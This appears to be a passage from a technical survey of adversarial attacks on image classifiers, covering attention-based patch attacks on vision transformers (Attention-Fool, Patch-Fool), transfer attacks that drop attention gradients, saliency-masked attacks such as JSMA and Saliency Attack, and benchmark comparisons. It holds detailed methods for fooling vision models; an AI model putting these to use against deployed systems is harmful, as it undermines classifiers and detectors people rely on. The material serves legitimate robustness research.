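The normalisation also makes the smooth maximum behave much like an average. With 64-dimensional queries and keys, a key of average length has a mean score between about −1/8 and 1/8, so the weights of any two heads differ by a factor of at most 1.3. The weights can differ by more only if the patch's key becomes much longer than the others. Accordingly, a plain average over heads and layers worked about as well, leaving DeiT-B with 17.5% accuracy compared with 19.3% for the smooth maximum. Using only the highest-scoring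 head left it with 58.5%.

### Cross-entropy with and without Attention-Fool

The full attack adds one of these losses to cross-entropy. Lovisotto and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images, using 250 steps of PGD and a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. Models marked 384 take images of 384 by 384 pixels. The patch covers 0.17% of the image for these models and 0.5% for the others.

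| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | With class-token loss | Cross-entropy, momentum | With all-query loss, momentum | With class-token loss, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
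| DeiT-B-384 | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

Momentum alone lowered accuracy about as much as the class-token loss on the two ViT-B models, and far more on the DeiT models. Much of plain PGD's weakness was therefore an optimisation problem that momentum could fix without any attention loss. With momentum, adding the class-token loss lowered accuracy by another 11 points on ViT-B-384, but by only 4 on DeiT-B and 1 on DeiT-B-384. A gradient-free random search is no substitute, since it left every model with much higher accuracy than cross-entropy with momentum did.

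The gains also vary with the patch's position and the attacker's goal. With the patch in the centre and momentum on, the class-token loss lowered DeiT-B's accuracy from 20.9% to 11.7% but raised DeiT-B-384's accuracy from 42.3% to 45.9%. It brought no clear gain in targeted attacks. For example, the success rate rose from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B but fell from 23.8% to 22.4% on ViT-B-384. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses, because the cross-entropy that a targeted attacker minimises cannot fall below zero.

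The attack weakens quickly as the patch shrinks. Against attacks using the class-token loss, ViT-B kept 0.1% accuracy with a patch 16 pixels wide, 6.3% at 12 pixels and 50.1% at 8 pixels. DeiT-B kept 13.1%, 39.2% and 65.3%. The experiment had no cross-entropy baseline at the smaller sizes, so it doesn't show how the attention loss's advantage changes with patch size.

Lovisotto and colleagues did make that comparison on DETR, an object detector that runs a convolutional network first and feeds the cells of its feature map to a transformer as tokens. They tried to make it miss objects anywhere in the picture, using 1,000 steps and an attention loss on the first transformer layer only. The table shows mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 100. In each pair, the first figure is for cross-entropy alone and the second for cross-entropy with the attention loss.

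| DETR version | No attack | 64-pixel patch | 56-pixel patch | 48-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 → 21.0 | 37.7 → 28.2 | 42.1 → 34.9 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.3 | 17.7 → 7.3 | 24.1 → 14.7 | 27.7 → 18.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 → 2.1 | 32.1 → 3.3 | 37.9 → 9.8 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.7 | 34.7 → 4.2 | 38.3 → 6.8 | 41.3 → 17.1 |

The attention loss helped in all twelve cases, by 7 to 14 points with ResNet-50 and by 24 to 31 with ResNet-101. Even without cross-entropy, it beat cross-entropy alone in nine of the twelve. The loss may be particularly well suited to making a detector miss objects, since drawing attention away from them could be enough.

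Lovisotto and colleagues then put back the clean version of the one token they had targeted and left the other altered tokens in place. On the ResNet-101 version with a 64-pixel patch, this raised precision from 2.1 to 48.9. For a patch made with cross-entropy alone, the same replacement raised it only from 31.8 to 33.4. Attention-Fool therefore does almost all of its damage through the token it targets. The test doesn't separate the effect of the attention that the token attracts from the effect of the content it passes on, because the replacement restores both.

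### Patch-Fool

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, developed a similar white-box attack at about the same time. Patch-Fool also rewrites whole patches without limiting the change to each pixel, but it chooses the patch for each image and puts its attention loss after the softmax. It works in three steps:

1. For each patch, add up the attention weights it receives from all tokens and heads in the fifth layer, and pick the patch with the highest total.
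2. Compute the cross-entropy $J$ and, for every layer, the total attention $J_{\text{att}}^{(l)}$ that the chosen patch $p$ receives. The attacker maximises $J + 0.002 \sum_l J_{\text{att}}^{(l)}$.
3. Before updating the patch, remove from each layer's attention gradient any part that opposes the cross-entropy gradient.

Choosing the patch by attention made the attack modestly stronger than choosing it at random. With cross-entropy as the only loss, DeiT-B kept 22.1% accuracy when the patch was chosen by attention and 24.8% when it was chosen at random.

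The third step uses a projection. Write $g$ for the cross-entropy gradient and $u_l$ for the attention gradient of layer $l$. If $g \cdot u_l$ is negative, Patch-Fool replaces $u_l$ with

$$u_l - \frac{g \cdot u_l}{\|g\|^2}\, g .$$

For example, if $g = (1, 0)$ and $u_l = (-3, 2)$, the attention gradient opposes the cross-entropy gradient in the first coordinate. The projection removes that component and leaves $(0, 2)$.

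Fu and colleagues compared the losses on DeiT-B with 2,500 images, allowing the attacker one to four patches. The table again gives accuracy under attack in per cent:

| Loss | One patch | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 22.12 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Plain sum with the attention loss | 63.46 | 16.11 | 1.96 | 0.10 |
| Attention loss with projection | 18.95 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

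Adding the attention loss without the projection ruined the one-patch attack. With the projection, the loss improved on cross-entropy by about 3 points, or roughly 80 images, and attacks with more patches had little room to improve. The attention loss and cross-entropy may conflict because a patch can attract attention from every token and still pass on content that supports the correct class.

Patch-Fool's loss also has the softmax problem, because its gradient contains the factor $a(1-a)$. Lovisotto and colleagues tested this loss in their own setting, with a fixed patch and PGD with momentum. It left ViT-B with 17.5% accuracy and DeiT-B with 52.9%, whereas cross-entropy alone left them with 3.1% and 16.8%. They see this as confirmation that the loss should be applied before the softmax. But the DeiT-B result also resembles what Fu and colleagues found with a plain sum, so conflicting gradients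 may have contributed.

### Why transfer attacks drop the attention gradient

Attackers who make images on one transformer to fool another often do the opposite and weaken the attention path. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen et al., 2021) starts from the same product rule and sets $da_{ij}$ to zero. Its method, Pay No Attention (PNA), computes the attention weights as usual but treats them as constants during backpropagation. The loss is still cross-entropy.

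Wei and colleagues made adversarial images on ViT-B/16 with ten steps and a budget of 16/255. Dropping the attention gradient raised the average success rate of I-FGSM from 27.0% to 42.5% on other transformers, and from 10.6% to 18.8% on ordinary convolutional networks. They then divided the twelve layers into three groups and tried all eight combinations of keeping or dropping the gradient in each. Dropping it in all three groups worked best, and keeping it in all three worked worst.

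A path with a twentieth of the gradient can matter this much because the attack passes back through twelve layers, and the ratios that Lovisotto and colleagues measured for ViT-B add up to 0.87. This sum is only a rough guide, partly because some of the gradient bypasses the attention blocks through skip connections. Taking the sign of the gradient can also magnify the effect, since a small contribution can reverse the step at any pixel where the rest of the gradient is weak.

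Wei and colleagues offer two explanations. Using the attention gradient may produce changes that depend on details of attention specific to the surrogate, and it may favor changes that work only when many patches interact. Earlier research had linked such interactions to poor transfer.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) introduces ATT, an attack that dampens the attention gradient more selectively. ATT removes this gradient entirely in deep layers, where the researchers expect attention to be most specific to the model, and only scales it down in shallow ones. It also shrinks the largest token gradients in every part of the transformer instead of setting them to zero. The table shows average success rates in per cent for four surrogates. All three attacks use momentum and a budget of 16/255, and the convolutional victims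 include three adversarially trained models.

| Surrogate | Transformers: MI-FGSM | PNA | ATT | Convolutional networks: MI-FGSM | PNA | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 77.4 | 24.9 | 33.4 | 43.9 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 63.9 | 85.9 | 25.6 | 44.2 | 63.6 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 91.2 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 54.9 | 67.0 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 61.7 |

PNA's advantage was smaller in a later test by Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, PNA beat MI-FGSM by an average of 4 points on five transformers but did 2 points worse on six convolutional networks. Wu, Tan and colleagues found no gain on Inception-v3, where Ming and colleagues had found a gain of 11 points with the same surrogate. The two tests used different images and may have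 differed in other settings.

ATT's ablations also suggest that reducing extreme gradients helps wherever they occur, not only in the attention. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the success rate on transformers was 70.4% when only the attention gradient was adjusted, 68.8% when only the gradients of the queries, keys and values were, and 67.8% when only those of the feed-forward layers were. Changing the number of layers in which ATT cuts the attention gradient changed the success rate by less than two points, and Visformer-S did best with no cut.

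### How the threat models differ

Attention-Fool and PNA are compatible because they solve different problems. Attention-Fool's attacker knows the victim's query and key matrices, so the attack can exploit details specific to that model. The patch's pixels can take any value, which may be enough to move its key to the query cluster. PNA is designed for transfer attacks, where the victim's matrices differ from those of the model used to craft the attack. The attacker also has to spread a small perturbation over the whole image, which makes it harder to draw attention to any one token.

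Fu and colleagues compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50 on the same task under attacks of different strengths. When they limited changes within a single patch to 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. Without a limit, DeiT-S was the less accurate of the two, at 6.3% against 24.0% for ResNet-50. They also found that patches made for the centre of an image worked at neighbouring positions but poorly at distant ones, even on the same network. An attack that depends so much on position is unlikely to transfer easily to a different model.

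Adversarial training on faint changes also protected less well against patches than against such changes. It raised the accuracy of the small DeiT-Ti model from 0.1% to 41.8% under PGD with a budget of 2/255, but only from 4.0% to 22.5% against a single Patch-Fool patch.

Work on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, supports the same conclusion. In *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a visible patch to impose false labels across the image. The overlap between the network's output and the false labels was 5.9% for a model without attention, 29.3% for one with local attention and 74.6% for one with global attention. The models also differ in other ways, but a defence that caps attention weights and randomly drops some of them reduced the overlap by up to about 20%.

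Yuan and colleagues note that earlier research on classifiers found the reverse for faint changes to all pixels, with global attention more robust than local attention. They attribute the difference to both the type of attack and the task. The threat model could therefore plausibly explain why Attention-Fool and PNA treat attention gradients in opposite ways, but testing this directly would require applying Attention-Fool's loss to faint transfer attacks and PNA's gradient cut to visible patches on a known model.

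### Attention weights as a guide to important features

Heat-map losses designed for convolutional networks can fail on transformers. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the Grad-CAM attack ATA fooled transformers only 1% to 4% of the time, compared with 20% to 35% for I-FGSM. They attribute this to the important regions varying considerably from one transformer to another.

A 2025 attack called dSVA uses attention weights to decide which features to disrupt. It trains a generator to make the adversarial images. Let $F(x)$ be the features of the clean image at a chosen layer, and let $S$ hold the attention that the class token gives to each patch, averaged over heads. The generator learns to minimise the cosine similarity

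$$\cos\big(F(x) \odot S,\; F(x') \odot S\big) .$$

$S$ comes from the clean image, so dSVA uses attention to mark the features worth changing, much as FIA uses averaged gradients. The loss needs no class labels. Wu, Tan and colleagues multiply $S$ by 100, but this factor cancels in the cosine.

They apply the loss to two surrogates trained on unlabeled images. DINO learned to match different views of the same image, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. For $F$, they use DINO's keys and MAE's queries, which transferred better than the layers' full outputs. Attacking both surrogates together gave an average success rate of 79% over twelve victims. CDA, an older generator attack, reached 76% with an ordinary ViT-B/16 as its surrogate, and ATT reached 55%.

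The attention weighting explains only part of this result. It consistently helped when the surrogate was DINO or MAE alone, but sometimes slightly hurt the joint attack, mainly on victims that the attack already fooled often. On a ViT trained with labels, it made the attack worse. Wu, Tan and colleagues found that this model's attention maps were noisier, and that in its deeper layers they became nearly uniform and no longer highlighted the object.

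## Saliency used to choose which pixels to change

An attacker can also keep a classification loss and use saliency only to decide where to change the image. Papers call both kinds of attack "saliency-based" or "attention-guided", but here the heat map is not the thing being optimised. With a mask $M$ that is 1 for salient pixels and 0 for the rest, the iterative step becomes

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\, M \odot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big) .$$

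The loss $J$ still determines the direction of every change. The mask only restricts which pixels can change, much as Patch-Fool uses attention weights to pick a patch.

In principle, a mask can't make a white-box attack stronger, because any image the attacker can reach with the mask is also within the budget without it. To first order, moving every pixel value by $\epsilon$ raises the loss by up to $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, and a mask keeps only the salient terms of that sum. If the salient region covers 35% of the image, masking cuts the Euclidean size of the change by about 41%, since $\sqrt{0.35} \approx 0.59$. Lowering $\epsilon$ by 41% across the whole image gives the same Euclidean size and keeps 59% of the rise in loss, so the mask is better at that size only if the salient region holds more than 59% of $\sum_i |g_i|$.

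### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted white-box attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible. For each pixel $i$, the attacker computes how brightening it would affect the output $F_t$ for the target class and the combined outputs for all the other classes:

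$$u_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

The pixel's score is $u_i\,|r_i|$ if $u_i$ is positive and $r_i$ is negative, and zero otherwise. Few pixels meet both conditions alone, so JSMA scores pairs, adding up the two pixels' derivatives before multiplying. In this example, pixels A and B come from Papernot and colleagues, and C is an addition:

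| Pixels brightened | $u$ | $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| A and B | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| A and C | 7 | −2.9 | 20.3 |
| B and C | 1.5 | −9 | 13.5 |

Only pixel C qualifies by itself, but A and B form the best pair. A slightly boosts the other classes and B harms the target class, but each pixel offsets the other's unwanted effect.

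The attack is a greedy loop:

1. Compute the derivatives at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available and pick the highest.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Stop if the classifier returns the target class, the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels, or no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The choice of $F$ determines how much JSMA differs from cross-entropy. If $F$ is the softmax output, the probabilities add up to 1, so $r_i = -u_i$ and a pixel's score is $u_i^2$. The attack would then pick the pixels whose brightening most reduces the targeted cross-entropy loss. Papernot and colleagues used the logits instead, because the softmax can produce extreme derivatives. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini and Wagner's version uses the softmax output.

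When the score is computed from logits, it weights every rival class equally, however unlikely that class is. Suppose there are ten classes, and brightening a pixel raises the target logit at a rate of 5 and each of the others at a rate of 1. The sum $r_i$ over the nine rivals is 9, so the pixel scores zero, even though brightening it increases the target's lead over every rival.

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. They tried to make the classifier mistake each of 30,000 images for each of the nine wrong digits, 270,000 attempts in total, and allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded 97.1% of the time, and successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. A version that darkened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time.

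These results are for a small, undefended network, and the method scales badly with image size. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs of input values. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per MNIST image, but *Adversarial Examples* describes JSMA as very slow.

### Masks in gradient attacks

Later attacks compute a map of the whole image and apply it to an ordinary gradient step. In *FineFool*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2018) multiplied the gradient of a margin loss by a soft mask, which scales each pixel's change instead of allowing or forbidding it. They built the mask by comparing the image's colours with the feature maps of a shallow layer, aiming to concentrate the changes on the object's outline. The mask isn't computed for a particular class, so it isn't a heat map in the strict sense.

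Against a ResNet-v2 in the white-box setting, FineFool succeeded 97.3% of the time with an average $L_2$ change of 46.7, compared with 97.0% and 48.9 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. When the attacks were transferred between three networks, FineFool's success rates ranged from 0.4 percentage points lower than Carlini and Wagner's to 3.3 points higher. FineFool also penalises the size of the change and stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, so the mask may not be the reason the changes are small. Chen, Zheng and colleagues did not test the attack with only the mask removed.

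In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) used a hard mask to confine changes to salient regions. They also gave every pixel in a superpixel, a group of adjoining pixels with similar colours, the same change. They reasoned that background changes are less useful, and that noise varying from pixel to pixel is easy to detect or filter out.

Requiring all pixels in a superpixel to change by the same amount restricts the attack more than the mask alone does. If four pixels in a superpixel have gradients of 3, −2, 2 and −1, separate changes raise the loss by $8\epsilon$, but a shared change raises it by only $2\epsilon$. According to student slides on the paper by 이상영, the restrictions weakened a single-step attack, but the multi-step version still succeeded nearly 100% of the time in the white-box setting.

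The slides also give a result for pooling, a defence that merges neighbouring pixels. With a budget of 16/255 and a pooling window 5 pixels wide, the restricted attack succeeded 79.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for the ordinary iterative attack. The superpixels probably account for most of the difference, since merging neighbours has little effect on a change they share. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that more superpixels make an attack stronger but less robust.

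Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MS-GAGA*, attacked deepfake detectors, classifiers that separate real images from generated ones. One of their two attack methods, saliency-guided PGD, multiplies each sign step by a map of the loss gradient's absolute values:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y)) \odot |\nabla_x J| .$$

If the attacker computes the map at the current image, the product is $\nabla_x J$, because a number's sign times its absolute value is the number. The "guided" step is then ordinary gradient ascent, and the map only restores the magnitudes that PGD discards. If the map comes from the clean image and stays fixed, the product equals the gradient exactly only for a step taken from that image.

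Saliency-guided PGD fooled the two detectors 43.8% and 35.1% of the time, compared with 98.2% and 97.6% for the other method. But it altered the images less, with a structural similarity to the originals of 82.1 against 67.5, where 100 means identical. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the saliency map, since the other method also uses momentum, random image transformations and several surrogates. Choosing between the two methods' images raised the success rates to 99.6% and 98.8%, so the guided attack added little to the stronger method.

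Restricting an attack to a mask can leave its success rate almost unchanged if the attack is stronger than it needs to be. *CAMERAS* (2021) ran PGD with a budget of 12/255 but confined it to regions that the paper's heat map marked as important. The changes became much less visible, while the success rate stayed the same.

*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) replaces the mask with a penalty. Its black-box attack uses a generator, and the training loss penalises changes to low-attention areas in a compressed representation of the image. The loss therefore uses saliency to constrain where the attack makes changes, but the attack does not try to disrupt the saliency itself.

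### Masks in query attacks

In a query attack, the attacker cannot see the victim's gradients, so saliency can help by narrowing the search for pixels to change. This can save queries, and *STROKE* (2026) notes that each query takes time, may cost money and counts towards any rate limit. However, most saliency maps also need gradients.

*Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with a salient-object detector, a separate network that finds the main object from the image alone. Computing the mask requires no queries to the victim model, but the mask marks what stands out in the picture, which may differ from what the victim model relies on.

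They first added the mask to two existing query attacks. Parsimonious Attack searches for the best pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ changes over the whole image, and Square Attack tries random square patches after starting with vertical stripes. The victim was Inception-v3, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 10,000 images. Dai and colleagues measured visibility with most apparent distortion (MAD), where lower is better, and treated a score of 30 or less as basically imperceptible, a threshold they chose from example images. All columns except MAD are in per cent:

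| Attack | Success, 3,000 queries | Success, 10,000 queries | Success with MAD ≤ 30, 10,000 queries | MAD, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | 92.4 | 98.5 | 14.8 | 53.0 |
| Parsimonious, masked | 88.9 | 96.0 | 12.6 | 45.4 |
| Square | 98.3 | 99.6 | 2.4 | 57.7 |
| Square, masked | 87.5 | 96.0 | 22.8 | 38.7 |
| Saliency Attack | 84.3 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 12.6 |

With up to 10,000 queries, the mask lowered each attack's success rate by about 3 points. With only 3,000, it lowered Square Attack's success rate by nearly 11 points, so it did not make that search more efficient. The mask reduced the average distortion of both attacks, but Parsimonious Attack produced slightly fewer imperceptible successes with it. Masking improved the MAD score of 94.3% of Square Attack's images but only 68.1% of Parsimonious Attack's.

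The masked versions still change nearly every pixel inside the mask, about 35% of the image. Dai and colleagues therefore designed Saliency Attack to change much less. It raises a margin loss as follows:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keep only the parts inside the mask.
2. Try adding and subtracting $\epsilon$ in each block, and rank the blocks by their effect on the loss.
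3. Take the best block, split it into smaller blocks, and flip the sign of the change in each to see whether the loss improves.
4. Keep splitting while the result improves, then go back to the next best block. If the attack still fails, start again with smaller initial blocks.

They then ran the same search inside the mask, outside it and without a mask, on 1,000 images. Except for queries and MAD, the figures are in per cent:

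| Search area | Average queries | Success | Success with MAD ≤ 30 | Pixels changed | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask | 1,958 | 93.6 | 86.2 | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| Whole image | 2,563 | 95.5 | 79.6 | 4.2 | 16.4 |
| Outside the mask | 3,128 | 78.2 | 57.0 | 6.5 | 21.6 |

With the mask, the attack used 24% fewer queries and 66 more images counted as imperceptible successes, but 19 fewer images fooled the classifier overall. Step 2 alone could explain about half of the saving in queries. Ranking all 256 blocks of the full image takes 512 queries, while ranking only the blocks in a mask that covers 35% of the image takes about 180.

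Most of the gain in invisibility comes from the search rather than the mask. Without a mask, the block search had a MAD of 16.4, far below the 38.7 of masked Square Attack. Attacking the background was less effective, but changes outside the mask still fooled the classifier on 78.2% of the images.

A mask can raise the success rate when the search works poorly on large images. *PICA* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate images and keeps the best. It confined the search to the salient pixels in a small proxy network's heat map, then kept only one of every two neighbouring pixels in a checkerboard pattern.

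After 10,000 evaluations per image, the search restricted to the saliency mask reduced Inception-v3's accuracy on 100 images from 83% to 2%, while an evolutionary attack on the whole image reduced it to 18%. ResNet-101's accuracy fell from 85% to 0% with the restricted search and to 7% with the whole-image attack. These figures combine the effects of the mask and the checkerboard.

### Finding the salient region with queries

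An attacker can also query the victim model to find out which parts of an image its prediction relies on. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, 2026) hides random sets of superpixels and records the model's confidence each time. A superpixel's importance is the average confidence over the queries in which it stays visible. SPARC then divides the perturbation budget among the superpixels in proportion to their importance and changes the most important ones first.

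In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, SPARC succeeded 99.6% of the time with an average of 72 queries, including those used to build the map. In the same comparison, Square Attack succeeded 92.9% of the time and needed 1,100 queries. SPARC limits the total size of the change, while Dai and colleagues capped the change to each pixel, so SPARC's results are not directly comparable with theirs.

Ho, Nguyen and Le list Saliency Attack at 87.5%, 12 points behind SPARC. Dai and colleagues reported the same figure for 30,000 queries, but as the share of images with a MAD of 30 or less. The ordinary success rate they reported for Saliency Attack was 94.8%, so part of SPARC's apparent lead may come from comparing different measures.

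SPARC did less well in targeted attacks, with a success rate of 65.7% and an average of 1,614 queries. BABIES-DCT, which makes wave-like changes across the image, reached 99.2% with 9,429 queries and a much larger perturbation. Building up evidence for a new class may require changing more of the image than disrupting the evidence for the original class, which may take only a few regions.

Other query attacks narrow the search without a saliency map. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura et al., 2025) changes areas defined by the image's superpixels, and improved success rates by an average of 2.10% over existing attacks, mostly on robust models. *STROKE* builds its changes from a few tilted rectangles. *GreedyPixel* (2025) works through the image pixel by pixel, somewhat like JSMA but without the victim model's gradients, and changes only a small, highly salient subset of pixels. SPARC combines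 superpixels with saliency, so its low query count doesn't show how many queries the saliency map saves over superpixels alone.

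## White-box and transfer results under common test settings

Researchers who introduce an attack usually choose the surrogate model, the victim models and the attacks they compare it with. Two benchmarks, from 2023 and 2026, reran many of these attacks under shared settings, and most of the gains over cross-entropy were smaller than in the original papers. Both benchmarks mainly test transfer. In white-box attacks on ordinary networks, there is almost no room to improve on cross-entropy.

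### White-box attacks on undefended networks

In their FIA experiments, Wang, Guo and colleagues also showed each adversarial image to the network they had made it on. The table gives these white-box success rates in per cent:

| Network | MI-FGSM | NRDM | FDA | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 98.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.3 | 77.0 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.8 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
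| VGG-16 | 100.0 | 93.2 | 95.7 | 99.8 |

None of the feature losses beats cross-entropy on any of the four networks. FIA's success rate is within two points of cross-entropy's on three of them but ten points lower on Inception-ResNet-v2, where it leaves about 100 more images correctly classified. NRDM and FDA, which do not weight features by importance, trail cross-entropy by 4 to 22 points.

A likely reason is that a feature loss has no term for the final decision. FIA also uses the same directions throughout, computed from the clean image, while the cross-entropy gradient is recomputed at every step from the network's current output.

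FIA's lower success rate on the surrogate did not extend to other networks. The adversarial images it generated using Inception-ResNet-v2 fooled Inception-v4 77.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for MI-FGSM, so white-box success is a poor predictor of transfer.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern on ResNet-50. MI-FGSM already succeeds on 99.9% of the images. P2FA reaches 100%, but BFA (98.4%), FIA (98.0%) and NAA (84.7%) do worse than MI-FGSM.

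### White-box attacks on defended networks

A better loss can raise the attack success rate more on adversarially trained networks, because an ordinary attack fails on many images. PGD with cross-entropy often overestimates these networks' robustness, so evaluators turned to margin losses and ensembles of attacks, as Yu and colleagues note in their 2025 analysis of numerical errors. The usual benchmark is AutoAttack, the ensemble that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020.

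Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, used internal features to attack defended networks in the white-box setting. Their attack starts with some training:

1. Freeze the defended network and train a small classifier on the output of each block. It averages every feature map over its cells and applies one linear layer.
2. Choose a block and mix the logits $h$ of its small classifier with the network's own logits $z$, giving $u = \beta\, h + (1-\beta)\, z$.
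3. Raise a rescaled cross-entropy loss on $u$, using momentum and shrinking steps. Ignore $h$ whenever the small classifier already gets the image wrong.
4. Repeat with other values of $\beta$. The strongest version also aims at each wrong class in turn.

Step 3 divides $u$ by the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. If the correct class still has the highest mixed logit, this makes its lead exactly 1. Its probability is then at most about 0.73, so the factor $1 - p_y$, which shrinks cross-entropy gradients, stays at about 0.27 or more.

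Yu, Gao and Xu first attacked seven published defences one block at a time. Some of these networks held up well against PGD attacks on the output but failed badly when the attack targeted an earlier block. The weakest block was usually the next-to-last residual block, although in one defence it was the sixth from the end.

Yu, Gao and Xu report that the full LAFEAT attack was stronger on defended CIFAR-10 networks than AutoAttack as it stood in November 2020, and needed fewer forward passes per image in the worst case. Internal features can therefore help a white-box attack on a defended network. But LAFEAT's loss is a classification loss with extra classifiers attached, and contains no heat map or importance weights. The rescaling, shrinking steps and repeated targets may also account for part of its lead.

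The evidence for LAFEAT doesn't show whether a saliency-based loss would beat AutoAttack on an adversarially trained network. The two transfer benchmarks don't show this either, because in both the attacker has no access to the defended model's gradients.

### Transfer in the 2026 benchmark

The comparison below covers ResNet-50, which Wang and colleagues used to generate the adversarial images, and 12 other target models: three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained model, and most of the others try to clean the image before classifying it.

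Several of the benchmark's printed averages do not match the success rates beside them. It prints 22.7% for ATA, whose 13 success rates average 28.0%, and 38.6% for FIA, whose rates average 41.0%. This table therefore gives averages, in per cent, recalculated from the individual success rates. OPS, in the last row, keeps the cross-entropy loss and computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations.

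| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 27.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| ATA | 99.8 | 30.0 | 12.4 | 24.9 | 28.0 |
| FIA | 98.0 | 59.1 | 24.7 | 31.8 | 41.0 |
| NAA | 84.7 | 52.8 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 40.6 |
| RPA | 95.1 | 82.7 | 52.2 | 46.2 | 60.2 |
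| P2FA | 100.0 | 93.2 | 69.5 | 48.8 | 69.3 |
| BFA | 98.4 | 90.4 | 73.5 | 52.3 | 71.1 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

FIA's advantage over MI-FGSM is almost entirely on convolutional networks. It succeeds 71.2% of the time on VGG-16, compared with 57.9% for MI-FGSM, but does slightly worse on ViT (12.6% against 14.5%). NAA's advantage is larger on the transformers (8 points) than on the convolutional networks (3 points). NAA is two points ahead of FIA in the printed averages, but the two are practically equal in the recomputed ones.

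ATA, the attack that adds a change in the Grad-CAM map to cross-entropy, scores within about two points of plain I-FGSM on every victim model. Wang and colleagues use the momentum-based MI-FGSM by default, except for attacks that change the optimisation procedure, but they don't state whether ATA ran with momentum. The comparison would be unfair to ATA if it ran without it.

The heat-map term added almost nothing to I-FGSM if ATA ran without momentum, and lowered the result by ten points if it ran with momentum. ATA's results therefore don't support Wang and colleagues' inclusion of heat maps among the objectives that can improve transfer. Their benchmark doesn't include AoA, whose log-boundary loss looked more promising in the AoA paper's own tests.

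A feature loss can work well without weighting features by importance. TAP, a 2018 attack that doesn't use these weights, enlarges the feature differences at every layer and smooths the perturbation. It fooled VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2 more than 93% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 65.8% for FIA.

### Comparison with cross-entropy attacks that vary the image

BFA and P2FA beat MI-FGSM by more than 30 points, which is a large gain from attacks in the class that changes the loss. However, MI-FGSM is an early baseline, and six attacks in the benchmark's gradient and input-transformation classes have higher averages than BFA:

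| Attack | What it changes | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STM | Mixes the image with versions in other styles | 73.0 |
| BSR | Shuffles and rotates blocks of the image | 74.0 |
| DeCoWA | Warps the image elastically | 74.4 |
| L2T | Learns which transformations to combine at each step | 76.4 |
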